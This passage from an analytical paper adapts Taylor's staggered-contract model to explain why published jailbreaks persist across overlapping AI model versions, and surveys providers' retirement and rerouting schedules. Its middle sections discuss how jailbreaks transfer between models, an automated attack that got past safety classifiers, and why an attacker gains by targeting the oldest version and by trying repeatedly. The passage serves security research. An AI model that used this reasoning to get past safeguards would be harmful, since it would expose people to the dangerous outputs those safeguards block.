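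The next table applies both comparisons to a permanent 1% rise in the money supply, with ω = 0.1. It shows how far output is above normal, in percent, calculated from the formulas for a and λ.

| Period | Taylor, two periods | Calvo, h = 2/3 (same completed length) | Calvo, h = 1/2 (average age of two periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
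| 4 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Total over all periods | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

In the mismatched comparison, Calvo contracts produce about two and a half times the total effect of Taylor contracts. When the average completed lengths match, they produce a little under one and a half times as much. The remaining gap comes from the spread of lengths around the average, since some Calvo contracts last far longer than two periods. It also matters which prices reset, because Taylor's timetable always starts with the oldest prices, which are usually the most out of date, while Calvo's rule is as likely to pick a price that changed last month as an older one.

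### A few long contracts

When contracts vary in length, the longest ones have a disproportionate effect on the persistence of output. Dixon and Kara (2004) model an economy in which 90% of firms have two-period contracts and 10% have eight-period contracts. The average length is only 2.6 periods, but output is markedly more persistent than if all contracts lasted two periods.

The contract lengths explain part of this. Two periods after a shock, every short contract has come up for reset, but three quarters of the long ones still date from before the shock. These make up 7.5% of all contracts, and the share falls to 5% after four periods and zero after eight. If ω is below 1, the multiplier adds to this overhang, because firms with short contracts compare themselves with an average that includes the long contracts and so adjust less at each reset.

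A mixture of fixed contract lengths can also behave like Calvo's model. When Dixon and Kara gave their economy the same distribution of completed contract lengths as a Calvo economy, the two responded to a shock almost identically. *Contract length heterogeneity and the persistence of monetary shocks* (Dixon and Kara, 2011) shows that the mixed model also fits American data well when it uses observed differences in how long prices last. This considerably weakens the original objection, because Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan gave all firms contracts of the same length. It also changes the explanation, since part of what looks like a multiplier relative to the average contract is ordinary overhang from the longest contracts.

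### Large shocks and early resets

In all these models, a firm must wait for its scheduled date or a random draw to change its price, however far out of line the price is. In state-dependent models, a firm can change its price at any time by paying a fixed "menu cost", named after the expense of printing new menus. It does so when the price is far enough out of line to justify the cost. This is an unscheduled reset, much like a developer's early withdrawal of an unsafe model version.

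Andrew Caplin and Daniel Spulber showed in *Menu Costs and the Neutrality of Money* (1987) that sticky prices need not affect output. In a simple example, each firm raises its price by 10% whenever rising costs have left it 10% too low, and firms' prices are spread evenly between 0% and 10% too low. A 1% increase in the money supply then brings a tenth of the firms to the 10% threshold. Each of them raises its price by 10%, so the average price immediately rises by 1%, matching the increase in the money supply, even though the other nine-tenths of firms haven't changed their prices.

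This exact result depends on the even spread and on prices that only need to rise. Mikhail Golosov and Robert Lucas built a more realistic model in 2007, with large shocks to individual firms in both directions. The firms that pay to change their prices are still mostly those whose prices are furthest from where they should be, so the average price moves quickly. Bils and colleagues put the contract multiplier in this model well below one. A large shock shortens the adjustment further, because it makes changing prices worth the cost for many firms at once.

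This objection is weaker when one firm sells many products. Taylor cites work by Fernando Alvarez and Francesco Lippi in which a firm pays a single cost to reprice everything it sells. Many of those prices were already close to right, so price changes are less concentrated on the prices most out of line. With many products, the economy responds to a monetary shock as it would with staggered contracts.

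Surveys suggest that firms change prices both on a timetable and in response to events. Among more than 11,000 European firms, a third said that they reviewed prices mainly on a timetable, while two thirds allowed for changes in response to events. Wages follow a timetable more closely, though a big enough shock can also prompt changes. Researchers in Iceland first found that wage changes mostly followed a timetable, but a later study focused on the global financial crisis found more evidence of responses to events. High inflation also shortens contracts, but American union contracts still lasted more than a year on average during the inflation of the 1970s.

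### Slow news

A firm can also respond late because it hasn't yet heard about the shock or thought through what to do about it. Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed replacing sticky prices with sticky information. In their model a firm may change its price every period but updates its plans only occasionally. In Taylor's four-period example, a firm under a staggered contract might charge 1.015 in every period, while under sticky information it could plan to charge 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 and follow that path even if news arrives in the meantime.

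Koenig's firms behave like this too, so his equation shows how slow news works. Let u be the share of firms that haven't yet taken account of the shock. The part of the adjustment in the price level that is still to come is

u / (u + ω(1 − u))

If half the firms have heard the news and ω is 0.1, 91% of the adjustment is still to come, because the informed firms don't want to move far ahead of the others. Once the last firm has heard it, u is zero and the whole effect disappears.

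The main attraction of the theory is that inflation itself becomes persistent, because firms go on raising prices according to old plans. Taylor objects that firms very rarely schedule price or wage rises this way, except in long union contracts. The two kinds of delay can also combine. In *Monetary Shocks in Models with Observation and Menu Costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2018), firms pay both to find out about conditions and to change a price. For the same frequency of price changes, the cost of finding out makes a monetary shock's effect on output considerably larger if the shock is small or if firms don't know about it.

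### Telling the models apart in data

A slow recovery in output is compatible with most of these models, so economists need records of individual contracts to choose between them.

| Model | Pattern of resets | Course of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, one length | A peak at N periods | Old contracts run out by N; an effect remains only if new ones follow them |
| Calvo | The same chance at every age | A smooth decline with a long tail |
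| Mixed fixed lengths | Several peaks | Late adjustment mostly in the longest contracts |
| Relative contracts | As in Taylor's model | Past inflation helps predict current inflation, even after allowing for expectations |
| State-dependent | More resets after large shocks, especially of badly outdated prices | A fast response, and faster for larger shocks |
| Sticky information | Frequent changes along old plans | The effect ends when the last firm has updated its plans |

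The timing of wage resets fits Taylor's fixed contract lengths better than Calvo's constant chance of a reset. Taylor's survey reports that the chance of a change in French wage agreements is above 40% at twelve months and below 10% at other times. Guerrieri's estimates from aggregate price data reject a single length for all contracts, so a mixture of fixed lengths fits better than either simple model.

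A multiplier can't be detected from the timing of price changes alone, so Bils and colleagues examined their size, using the records behind the American consumer price index for the three largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 2008. They estimated how the prices that firms would choose on resetting changed from month to month. If firms hold back to stay near their competitors' prices, these reset prices should rise gradually for many months after an inflationary shock. Instead, an unusually large rise in one month predicted a fall in the following months. The model that best fit the data had state-dependent pricing and no reason for firms to follow one another.

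The paper considers whether the multiplier could be rescued by assuming that the central bank quickly offsets every shock. Under that assumption, firms that follow one another no longer produce a long upward creep in reset prices, but the multiplier practically disappears too, and inflation becomes far smoother than it really is. This evidence counts heavily against a large multiplier in consumer prices. It doesn't directly test wage setting, where Huang and Liu, Erceg, and Kim found the strongest reasons for people to keep their wages close to one another's.

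## Theory: the model rewritten for jailbreak exposure

This section adapts Taylor's model to jailbreaks. The adaptation is new, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative, not measured. It shows what pattern to expect in the evidence if overlapping versions were the main reason published jailbreaks keep working.

### Matching the parts

A model version takes the place of a labour contract, since both stay fixed for a promised time while conditions change. Taylor's contract length N becomes the commitment length, the period for which a developer promises to keep a version available. The contract wage becomes the version's weakness w, which runs from 0 (the published jailbreak never works) to 1 (it always works).

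| Taylor's model | Counterpart for jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Contract | Model version |
| Contract length, N | Commitment length |
| Contract wage above normal, x | Weakness of a version, w |
| Price level, p | Average exposure, A |
| α, the share of a deviation that the next contract keeps | k, the share of existing weakness that a new version keeps |
| Pressure to correct, βγ, which lowers α | The developer's effort to remove the weakness, which lowers k |

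With four versions in service, each with a quarter of the use, average exposure has the same form as Taylor's price equation:

Aₜ = (wₜ + wₜ₋₁ + wₜ₋₂ + wₜ₋₃) / 4

This assumes that customers stay on a version until it retires and then move to the newest one. In practice, support periods and customer behavior are less regular, but equal cohorts (groups of customers who share a version) keep the arithmetic simple.

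### A complete fix in every new version

Suppose the commitment length is four quarters. At the start of each quarter the oldest version retires and a new one takes over its customers. In quarter 0 somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on all four versions, and from quarter 1 every new version resists it completely.

Average exposure falls from 1 in quarter 0 to (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 in quarter 1, then to 0.5, 0.25 and 0 over the next three quarters. All of this is overhang, because the jailbreak works only on versions that were already in service when it came out. Weakest-version exposure stays at 1 through quarter 3 and drops to 0 in quarter 4, when the last old version leaves service. A service-level fix on all four versions would still bring both measures to 0 at once.

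Exposure over the four quarters adds up to 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25, the equivalent of 2.5 quarters of full exposure. If commitments last N quarters, the total is (N + 1)/2.

This result depends on a strict timetable. If each version had a one-in-four chance of replacement every quarter, as in Calvo's contracts, 32% of the exposure would remain on average after four quarters. Much of that difference arises because the versions in use would last longer. A quarterly chance of 0.4, which keeps the average lifetime of versions in use at four quarters, would leave 0.6⁴, or 13%.

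Mixing short and long commitments also lengthens the tail of exposure, as Dixon and Kara found for contracts. Suppose half of all use is on versions with two-quarter commitments and half on versions with six-quarter ones. Average exposure over successive quarters is 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.25, 0.17, 0.08 and 0. The total is still 2.5 quarters, but weakest-version exposure stays at 1 for six quarters instead of four. A few long commitments therefore barely change the average victim's exposure but greatly help an attacker who can choose which version to target.

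Expected total exposure comes from the length of the commitments, not their overlap. Suppose the developer kept its four-quarter commitments but replaced every version on the same day once a year. When a jailbreak was published at a random time, the versions would be equally likely to have one, two, three or four quarters left, counting the current one, so the expected total would again be 2.5 quarters. Staggering does raise weakest-version exposure, which would average 2.5 quarters if all versions were replaced together but is always four when they overlap. If the developer made no long commitments and moved every customer to each new quarterly release, both measures would reach zero after one quarter.

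### When new versions inherit the weakness

In the first example, nothing outlasts the longest commitment. For exposure to last longer, the model needs a counterpart to Taylor's contract multiplier. That counterpart is carry-over, the weakness that a version released after publication shares with its predecessors. Suppose each new version has half the average weakness of the versions in service just before its release:

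wₜ = kAₜ₋₁, with k = 0.5

The first new version has a weakness of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so average exposure in quarter 1 is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. The next version's weakness is half of 0.875, or 0.4375, and exposure falls to (0.4375 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.73. In quarter 3, the new version's weakness is 0.37 and exposure is 0.58. By quarter 4, no version from before publication remains, but exposure is still (0.29 + 0.37 + 0.44 + 0.5)/4 = 0.40.

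| Quarter | Average exposure, complete fix | Weakness of newest version, with carry-over | Average exposure, with carry-over | Weakest-version exposure, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
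| 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the long run exposure shrinks by about 23% a quarter and never quite reaches zero.

The total has a simple formula. Each new version holds a quarter of the use for four quarters, so over its life it adds exactly its own weakness to the total. The weaknesses of all new versions add up to k times total exposure T. Therefore T = 2.5 + kT, or

T = 2.5 / (1 − k)

which is 5 quarters for k = 0.5. Taylor's total of 10/(1 − α) for the price level has the same form. At k = 0.25 the total is 3.3 quarters and at k = 0.9 it is 25, so a developer that removes most of the weakness each time gains far more than one that shortens its commitments by a quarter or two.

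The rule for k is questionable, though, because a developer may well start from its latest model, in which case the older versions still on sale don't influence the new one. If each version keeps half the weakness of its immediate predecessor, exposure runs 1, 0.875, 0.69, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.12, for a total of 3.5 quarters instead of 5. Exposure still outlasts the longest commitment, but by much less.

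Repeated tries, however, raise an attacker's chance of success. By quarter 8 the newest version has a weakness of about 0.10. If that is the chance of success on a single try, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed about 64% of the time, or 89% of the time on the weakest version still available. So even when the average carry-over looks small, a patient attacker can have nearly the same chance of success as before.

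### Where the comparison breaks down

Publishing a jailbreak affects every live version on the same day, whereas Taylor's shock enters through one group of contracts and takes time to spread. Exposure therefore starts at its peak instead of rising to it. A permanent increase in the money supply is a closer parallel than an unusually large wage settlement, because it makes all existing wages out of date at once.

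Expectations also no longer matter. Taylor's negotiators consider the wages that others will set later, but a developer has no reason to leave a weakness in this year's model because it expects one in next year's. Carry-over depends only on earlier models, so a credible promise of stricter safety training in future does not reduce exposure today.

The two cases differ most in motive. Workers want to keep up with other workers' pay, whereas no developer wants its new model to be as easy to jailbreak as the old one. *Sticky Price Models of the Business Cycle* raised a question about firms' prices that therefore applies here too: why would a new version's weakness depend on that of older versions when the developer is free to train it differently?

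Shared training may be one reason a jailbreak works on several model versions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small models fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 results. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the data lowered it slightly more, to 0.779. If a developer builds several versions on one pretrained base, a jailbreak for one is likely to work on the others unless someone trains them to resist it.

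A new base model offers less protection than the lower correlations suggest. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on others. A model from a new pretraining run broke on them 93% as often as the first, and one trained on different data 92% as often. People are likely to publish the jailbreaks that work best, and those carried over. The models' safety training did not target any prompt in the test, so the figures show how often jailbreaks carry over to new versions when nobody tries to fix them. The models also had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones.

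A new model version may also inherit weaknesses by imitating an old one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models with downloadable weights. When two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways internally, jailbreaks that were strong on one reliably worked on the other. The researchers then trained one model to copy another's answers to harmless requests, and jailbreaks written for the copy became more effective against the original. A developer that trains a new version partly on an old one's answers might therefore pass on weaknesses even if the training data contains no harmful examples. But this would require jailbreaks to transfer from the original to the copy, and the experiment measured the opposite direction.

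Neither of these ties depends on overlap. A successor built on the same pretrained base would inherit the weakness even if its predecessor had been retired before it launched. In Taylor's economy, by contrast, the multiplier disappears if all contracts begin and end together. Carry-over through shared training lengthens exposure, but it is not an effect of serving several versions at once.

Customers' wish for unchanged behaviour comes closer to Taylor's mechanism, because customers judge a new version against the one they are using. They have good reason to be careful, since an update can make right answers wrong. On one set of programming problems in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the pair of models, and the update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. The training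 method in *MUSCLE* (2024) reduces such losses by making a new version more compatible with its predecessor. It is unclear whether this would also preserve a jailbreak, since keeping correct answers to ordinary questions differs from keeping a failure to refuse.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the requests most likely to go wrong back to the old model. A customer who did this would keep the old version and its weaknesses in use alongside the new one. This would prolong the overhang rather than add to carry-over, and customers' caution in general seems more likely to have this effect.

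### Attackers choose their version

Many attackers can choose the version that is easiest to jailbreak, whereas nobody in Taylor's economy can choose the most generous contract in force. But that version may be less useful to attackers if it is a less capable model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their performance on biology questions and similar tests. Haiku 4.5, which was less capable to begin with, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost only 7.7%.

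The comparison is about capability and only indirectly about age, because Haiku is Anthropic's small model, not an old one. Differences between Anthropic's model lines were also larger than differences between successive versions of one line. An attacker probably loses much less capability by going back one version than by going back several.

In quarter 3 of the carry-over example, the last old version has a weakness of 1 and the newest version has a weakness of 0.37. An attacker with only one try does better with the old version unless its answers are worth less than 37% as much as the newest version's. An attacker with unlimited tries might prefer the newest version. Weakest-version exposure therefore overstates the danger from very old versions, but it is a fair guide when the versions in service are close in ability.

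### Service-level fixes that depend on the version

The examples assume that a service-level fix works equally well on every version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It compares two classifier systems, one guarding Claude Opus 4 and the other Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the grounds that the strength of the classifier mattered much more than the model behind it. But the paper's final system screens all traffic with a linear probe, then sends suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. The developer can put the separate classifier in front of several versions, while the probe is specific to one set of weights.

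Coverage can also be partial. Anthropic had put such classifiers on only three of the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, optimised in a single run, got past the classifier on each of the three in 92% to 100% of cases. A developer can protect many versions on the same day with a shared classifier, but a successful attack on it exposes them all just as quickly.

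### Four predictions

If a published jailbreak keeps working because versions overlap, average exposure should fall when old versions retire or customers migrate off them, and a pinned version should stay about as vulnerable as it was on the day of publication. A sudden improvement on a version whose weights have not changed would suggest a service-level fix instead.

In the extended version of the model, an old jailbreak should still work on versions released after its publication, though less often on each new one. *JailMeter* (2026) reports roughly this decline within model families. The extended version requires this result, but finding it would not confirm Taylor's mechanism, because shared training can carry weaknesses over without any overlap. A better test would compare developers that keep many old versions on sale with developers that keep few. If overlap helps weaknesses persist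 in new versions, they should fade more slowly at developers that keep many, even after allowing for how often each developer starts from a new pretrained base.

Because a service-level fix sits outside the model's weights, old and new versions behind the same classifier should become resistant on the same date. If the newest version became resistant first and older ones months later, the fix would be following the staggered pattern expected of a change to the weights.

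If the model is right, the timing of a fix should not depend on how severe the jailbreak is. Under a fixed timetable, a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons lasts as long as one that produces rude jokes, because both wait for the next release. This prediction is the most likely to fail, because developers can act before the next release when a jailbreak is dangerous. If the developer in the first example withdrew all its old versions at the start of quarter 1, total exposure would fall from 2.5 quarters to 1. If developers regularly did this for dangerous jailbreaks, their behaviour would resemble state-dependent pricing, and overlapping versions would mainly explain why mild jailbreaks survive.

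### Rival explanations

Slow reporting, the problem that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, can produce a long exposure even when no old versions remain in use. The developer may not notice a jailbreak published on an obscure forum. Until it does, new versions will be about as weak as old ones (k close to 1), and the timing of the improvement should depend on when the jailbreak is reported rather than when any version is retired.

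A developer may also respond with an incomplete fix that stops the published wording but not close variants. In a retest, this can look exactly like carry-over. Researchers can distinguish the two by trying the original text and several rewritten versions on each model. If only the rewritten versions work on models released after publication, the developer has blocked the published example but not the technique behind it.

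Unwillingness to fix is harder to observe, but providers' responses to reported jailbreaks give some evidence of it. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that it still worked on many leading models. They built a more general attack from it and reported that attack to several providers. Some never replied, and others said such problems were outside the scope of their bounty programmes. In the first example, average exposure seven months after publication would be 0.5 or 0.25, so overhang alone could explain why a jailbreak still works at that age. But Fire and colleagues do not list the models' release dates, and overhang cannot explain the result for any model released after the Reddit post.

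A flaw outside the model weights shows more clearly how much providers differ in their willingness to fix problems. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that lets an eavesdropper learn about a conversation from the pattern of its encrypted traffic. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October across the models it hosts on Azure. Other providers declined to act or never answered. The attack was not a jailbreak, and no provider had to wait for customers to change model version before protecting them. In data pooled across companies, however, these delays could easily be mistaken for staggered adoption.

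Finally, some exposure comes from copies that only their users can update. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot enforce a retirement date and, as Fire and colleagues point out, cannot delete copies on private machines. Average exposure may still decline as users move to newer models, probably with a long tail like that of random replacement. Weakest-version exposure can last indefinitely, because an attacker can keep the old file.

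## Observation: retirement schedules and the use of old versions

In the simplest form of the model, a published jailbreak stops working when the developer retires the last version released before the jailbreak was published. Developers announce retirement dates in advance, so anyone can estimate how long that will take. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's own API offered 18 versions on 3 December 2026. Sixteen were active and two were deprecated, meaning they still worked but Anthropic advised customers to switch to other versions. Anthropic usually promises to keep a version available for at least a year after release.

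### Anthropic's calendar for 2027

Suppose somebody had published a jailbreak on that day that worked on all 18 versions but failed on every later one. Suppose also that Anthropic retires each version on the earliest date it has given. Two versions have no such date ahead of them. The other 16, spread over five parallel product lines, would leave service as follows.

| Month in 2027 | Versions leaving service | Vulnerable versions left, out of 16 |
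|---|---|---|
| January | Opus 4.5 | 15 |
| February | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 13 |
| March | none | 13 |
| April | Opus 4.7 | 12 |
| May | Opus 4.8 | 11 |
| June | Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | 8 |
| July | Opus 5 | 7 |
| August | none | 7 |
| September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Haiku 5.5 | 2 |
| November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 0 |

Weakest-version exposure would stay at 1 until 9 November 2027, 341 days after publication. The 16 versions have about seven months left on average, so if each had the same share of use, total exposure would be close to the 2.5 quarters in the example with four-quarter commitments.

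The two versions missing from the table could make the tail longer. Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date on 15 October 2026, but by 3 December Anthropic had not announced its retirement. Because the company gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, Haiku 4.5 will remain available until at least February 2027. Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview in June 2026 but has not set a retirement date.

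In Taylor's economy every new contract replaces an old one, whereas this catalogue grew in 2026. Anthropic began the year with ten versions in service, added 16 and retired eight. When a developer releases versions faster but keeps each for about as long as before, the number in service grows. That gives an attacker more versions to try and the developer more to test and protect, but it doesn't lengthen the overhang.

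### How long versions last in practice

Except for Opus 4.5, the dates in the table are minimums. Eleven retired Claude versions have a date in their names, and they lasted between 12 months (Opus 4.1) and 25 months (Haiku 3) from that date, with a median of 14. The five with dates in 2025 all lasted 12 to 14 months, so Anthropic has recently retired versions soon after the minimum. If it continues, the last vulnerable versions in the example would leave its API between November 2027 and January 2028.

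Notice periods have also become shorter. Anthropic gave customers of Claude 2 and Sonnet 3 six months to move in 2025, but gave 60 or 61 days for each of its last three retirements. A developer that gave the shorter notice before retiring an easily jailbroken version would still need two months, even if it started on the day the jailbreak was published.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. The company adds in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. This supports the assumption of a fixed timetable, since a shortage of computing power has nothing to do with whether somebody has published a jailbreak.

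A retired model can remain available, however. Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users and offers API access on request. It intends to grant these requests liberally and hopes to eventually make other past models available again. An attacker who wants a vulnerable version may therefore find one that is no longer among the 18. But Opus 3 dates from early 2024 and would probably be much less useful for a dangerous project than a current model.

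### OpenAI's notice periods

OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model, but no minimum lifetime. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for image generators and specialised variants, such as its Codex models for programming. Preview models may get only about two weeks. Generally available versions could therefore shut down six months after release, but in practice they last much longer. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026 after 16 months, and o3 on the same day after almost 20. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months when it shuts down on 14 January 2027.

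OpenAI announced that last date on 14 October 2026, giving GPT-4o's customers three months' notice, half of what the company promises for generally available models. GPT-4.1's customers also got three months. The promised notice period is therefore a rough guide to how fast OpenAI retires its versions, and the actual retirement dates are a better one.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but two snapshots stayed in the API, where they are due to run for another eleven months. Someone with a jailbreak for GPT-4o could no longer use it in the app, but could still use it on any product built on one of those snapshots.

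Some copies of a model remain available after its shutdown date. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using the model. Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and OpenAI has not always retired those copies along with the original. According to a user-compiled list of dates for every API model in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but let fine-tuned copies run until October 2026. OpenAI's current rule is to shut down fine-tuned models together with the model they are based on.

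These periods all apply only in ordinary circumstances. OpenAI may move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" if a model has compliance or security problems. Anthropic's schedule includes no such exception, but the company withdrew Fable 5 within weeks of its release when the US government ordered it to. All three companies can therefore make an unscheduled reset, but a retirement schedule can't show how often they would do so because of a jailbreak.

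### The same version on other platforms

Cloud platforms that resell these models often set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's calendar applies to the platforms that Anthropic runs, while Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages on Google Cloud have separate ones. The Bedrock dates below come from Amazon's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and the Google Cloud dates come from Google's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. The Azure dates come from a schedule that Microsoft published in June 2026.

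| Version | End on the developer's own API | End on another platform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 (Bedrock, Canada) | 16 months later |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 23 August 2026 (Google Cloud) | 4 months later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 (Bedrock, US) | 5 months later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 (Bedrock) | 4 months later |
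| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 (Azure) | 2 months later |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 (Azure) | 3 months earlier |
| Claude Opus 3 | 5 January 2026 | 1 August 2025 (Google Cloud) | 5 months earlier |

The last vulnerable version may therefore stay available for several months after the developer's own retirement date. Most of the lag on Bedrock comes from different notice periods. For models launched there before 7 September 2026, AWS gives at least six months' notice, so when Anthropic announces a retirement 60 days ahead, the Bedrock copy usually lasts about four months longer. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most newer models also get six months' notice and the rest get 45 days. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's own terms, including the exception for safety.

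A reseller can also retire a model before its developer does. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for removal from the German company's AI service on 30 November 2026, more than six months before Anthropic's earliest retirement dates for them. Platforms make models available at different times too, as they did when Fable 5 returned in July 2026.

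Microsoft usually commits to keeping a version available for 18 months from launch, and its support policy rules out individual extensions. Microsoft's schedule gives GPT-5.1, from November 2025, the full 18 months, but most OpenAI versions launched since December 2025 get about 12. When a version retires, Microsoft automatically moves customers on standard deployments to the replacement, one region at a time. Customers with reserved capacity have to migrate themselves.

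A customer on a standard deployment can upgrade as soon as Microsoft names a new default version, wait until the old version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. If the customer refuses, the deployment stops working on the retirement date Microsoft has set. Refusing can therefore keep a vulnerable version in use for longer, but not past that date.

A provider can upgrade customers of the same version at different times, depending on their region and deployment type. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1 in eight regions. Its June schedule still listed both versions, with a retirement date of 1 October, presumably for customers on other types of deployment. In May, one researcher testing GPT-4o on Azure could have got an answer from GPT-5.1 while another, using a different type of deployment, got one from the original model.

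Azure's government cloud comes closer to replacing everything at once. Customers there can usually get only one version of each model, and the old and new versions overlap for 30 days. If the replacement is late, Microsoft keeps the old version available longer so that customers still get the 30 days. A short overlap is therefore possible even for customers who need stability.

### Closed to newcomers

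Several platforms close a version to new customers well before they retire it. Microsoft does this 12 months after launch. AWS does it when the notice period starts, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. Google blocks new access to its Gemini models on Google Cloud one month before retirement. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no comparable rule for their own APIs, where a deprecated model remains usable until its shutdown date.

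Where a platform closes old versions to new customers, weakest-version exposure can fall for them before it falls for others. On 3 December 2026, someone opening a Bedrock account could not have used Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, though both were still running. Existing customers could still use them, and so could anyone attacking a product those customers had built. Closing a version to new customers therefore does more to stop people misusing a raw API than to protect the chatbot of a company that hasn't upgraded.

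AWS also lets developers charge more for older Bedrock models once they enter "extended access", which follows at least three months of notice. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price was $6 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) and $30 per million output tokens, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* (2026). That is 50% more than the $4 and $20 that Google charged in December 2026 for Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model. A company still paying the higher price for a 2024 model probably finds it hard to switch models.

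### Google's automatic rerouting

Google has started sending Gemini API requests for old versions to newer ones, a practice Anthropic's naming rule forbids. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending every request for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on 8 October. From the same day, it sent requests for 3.5 Flash, which was less than five months old, to 3.6 Flash.

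Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements, records two further rounds of retirements. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash have gone to newer models since 1 December, after a month's notice. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google called its most capable model when it came out on 13 October, is due to follow on 15 December, after two weeks' notice.

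With rerouting, a version-bound fix can reach every customer of the old version on the same day, including those who have done nothing. Argon will have lasted nine weeks, and overhang would be a minor problem if every model were retired that quickly. But Google still offers Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2025, so an attacker on the Gemini API can still choose a version more than a year old.

Google Cloud customers are on a slower timetable. The 16 November 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still lists 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash as supported, over a month after the Gemini API had rerouted them. All four Gemini 1.5 versions on Google Cloud lasted exactly a year. In September 2026 Google Cloud also postponed the retirement of the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from October 2026 to March 2027.

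Rerouting can break customers' software. Programs written to call Gemini 2.5 Pro are not fully compatible with 3.8 Flash, and Google advised customers to update their code before the switch. Rerouting most hurts the companies that most need a stable version, which may be why the enterprise platform changes more slowly.

### Where customers go next

In the theoretical examples, customers of a retiring version always move to the newest one. In practice, the replacement is often an older version. Google sent users of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model from July 2026, although it had released several newer models. Anthropic recommended Haiku 4.5 to users of Haiku 3, who had to switch when Haiku 4.5 was six months old. In its June schedule, Microsoft suggested replacing GPT-4o mini, due to retire on 1 October 2026, with GPT-4.1 mini, due to retire thirteen days later.

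These choices make sense for price, speed and compatibility, but they can leave users without a fix that exists only in newer versions. If someone had published a jailbreak in September 2026 that worked on every Gemini model then available, a fix trained only into later models would not have helped the users whom Google moved to 3.5 Flash-Lite in December. In the example with four-quarter commitments, if each retiring version's customers moved to the oldest version still in service, average exposure would stay at 1 through quarter 3 and then drop to 0. Exposure would end on the same date as before, but it would total 4 quarters instead of 2.5 because every customer would stay exposed until then.

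Customers can also leave a version long before it retires. How quickly they leave affects average exposure more than the retirement date does. Suppose all use is on vulnerable versions when a jailbreak appears, and each month a fixed share of the customers still on them moves to a resistant version. If the share is 20%, average exposure after six months is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If it is 5%, average exposure is still 74%. Both cases could have the same retirement schedule and the same weakest-version exposure of 1.

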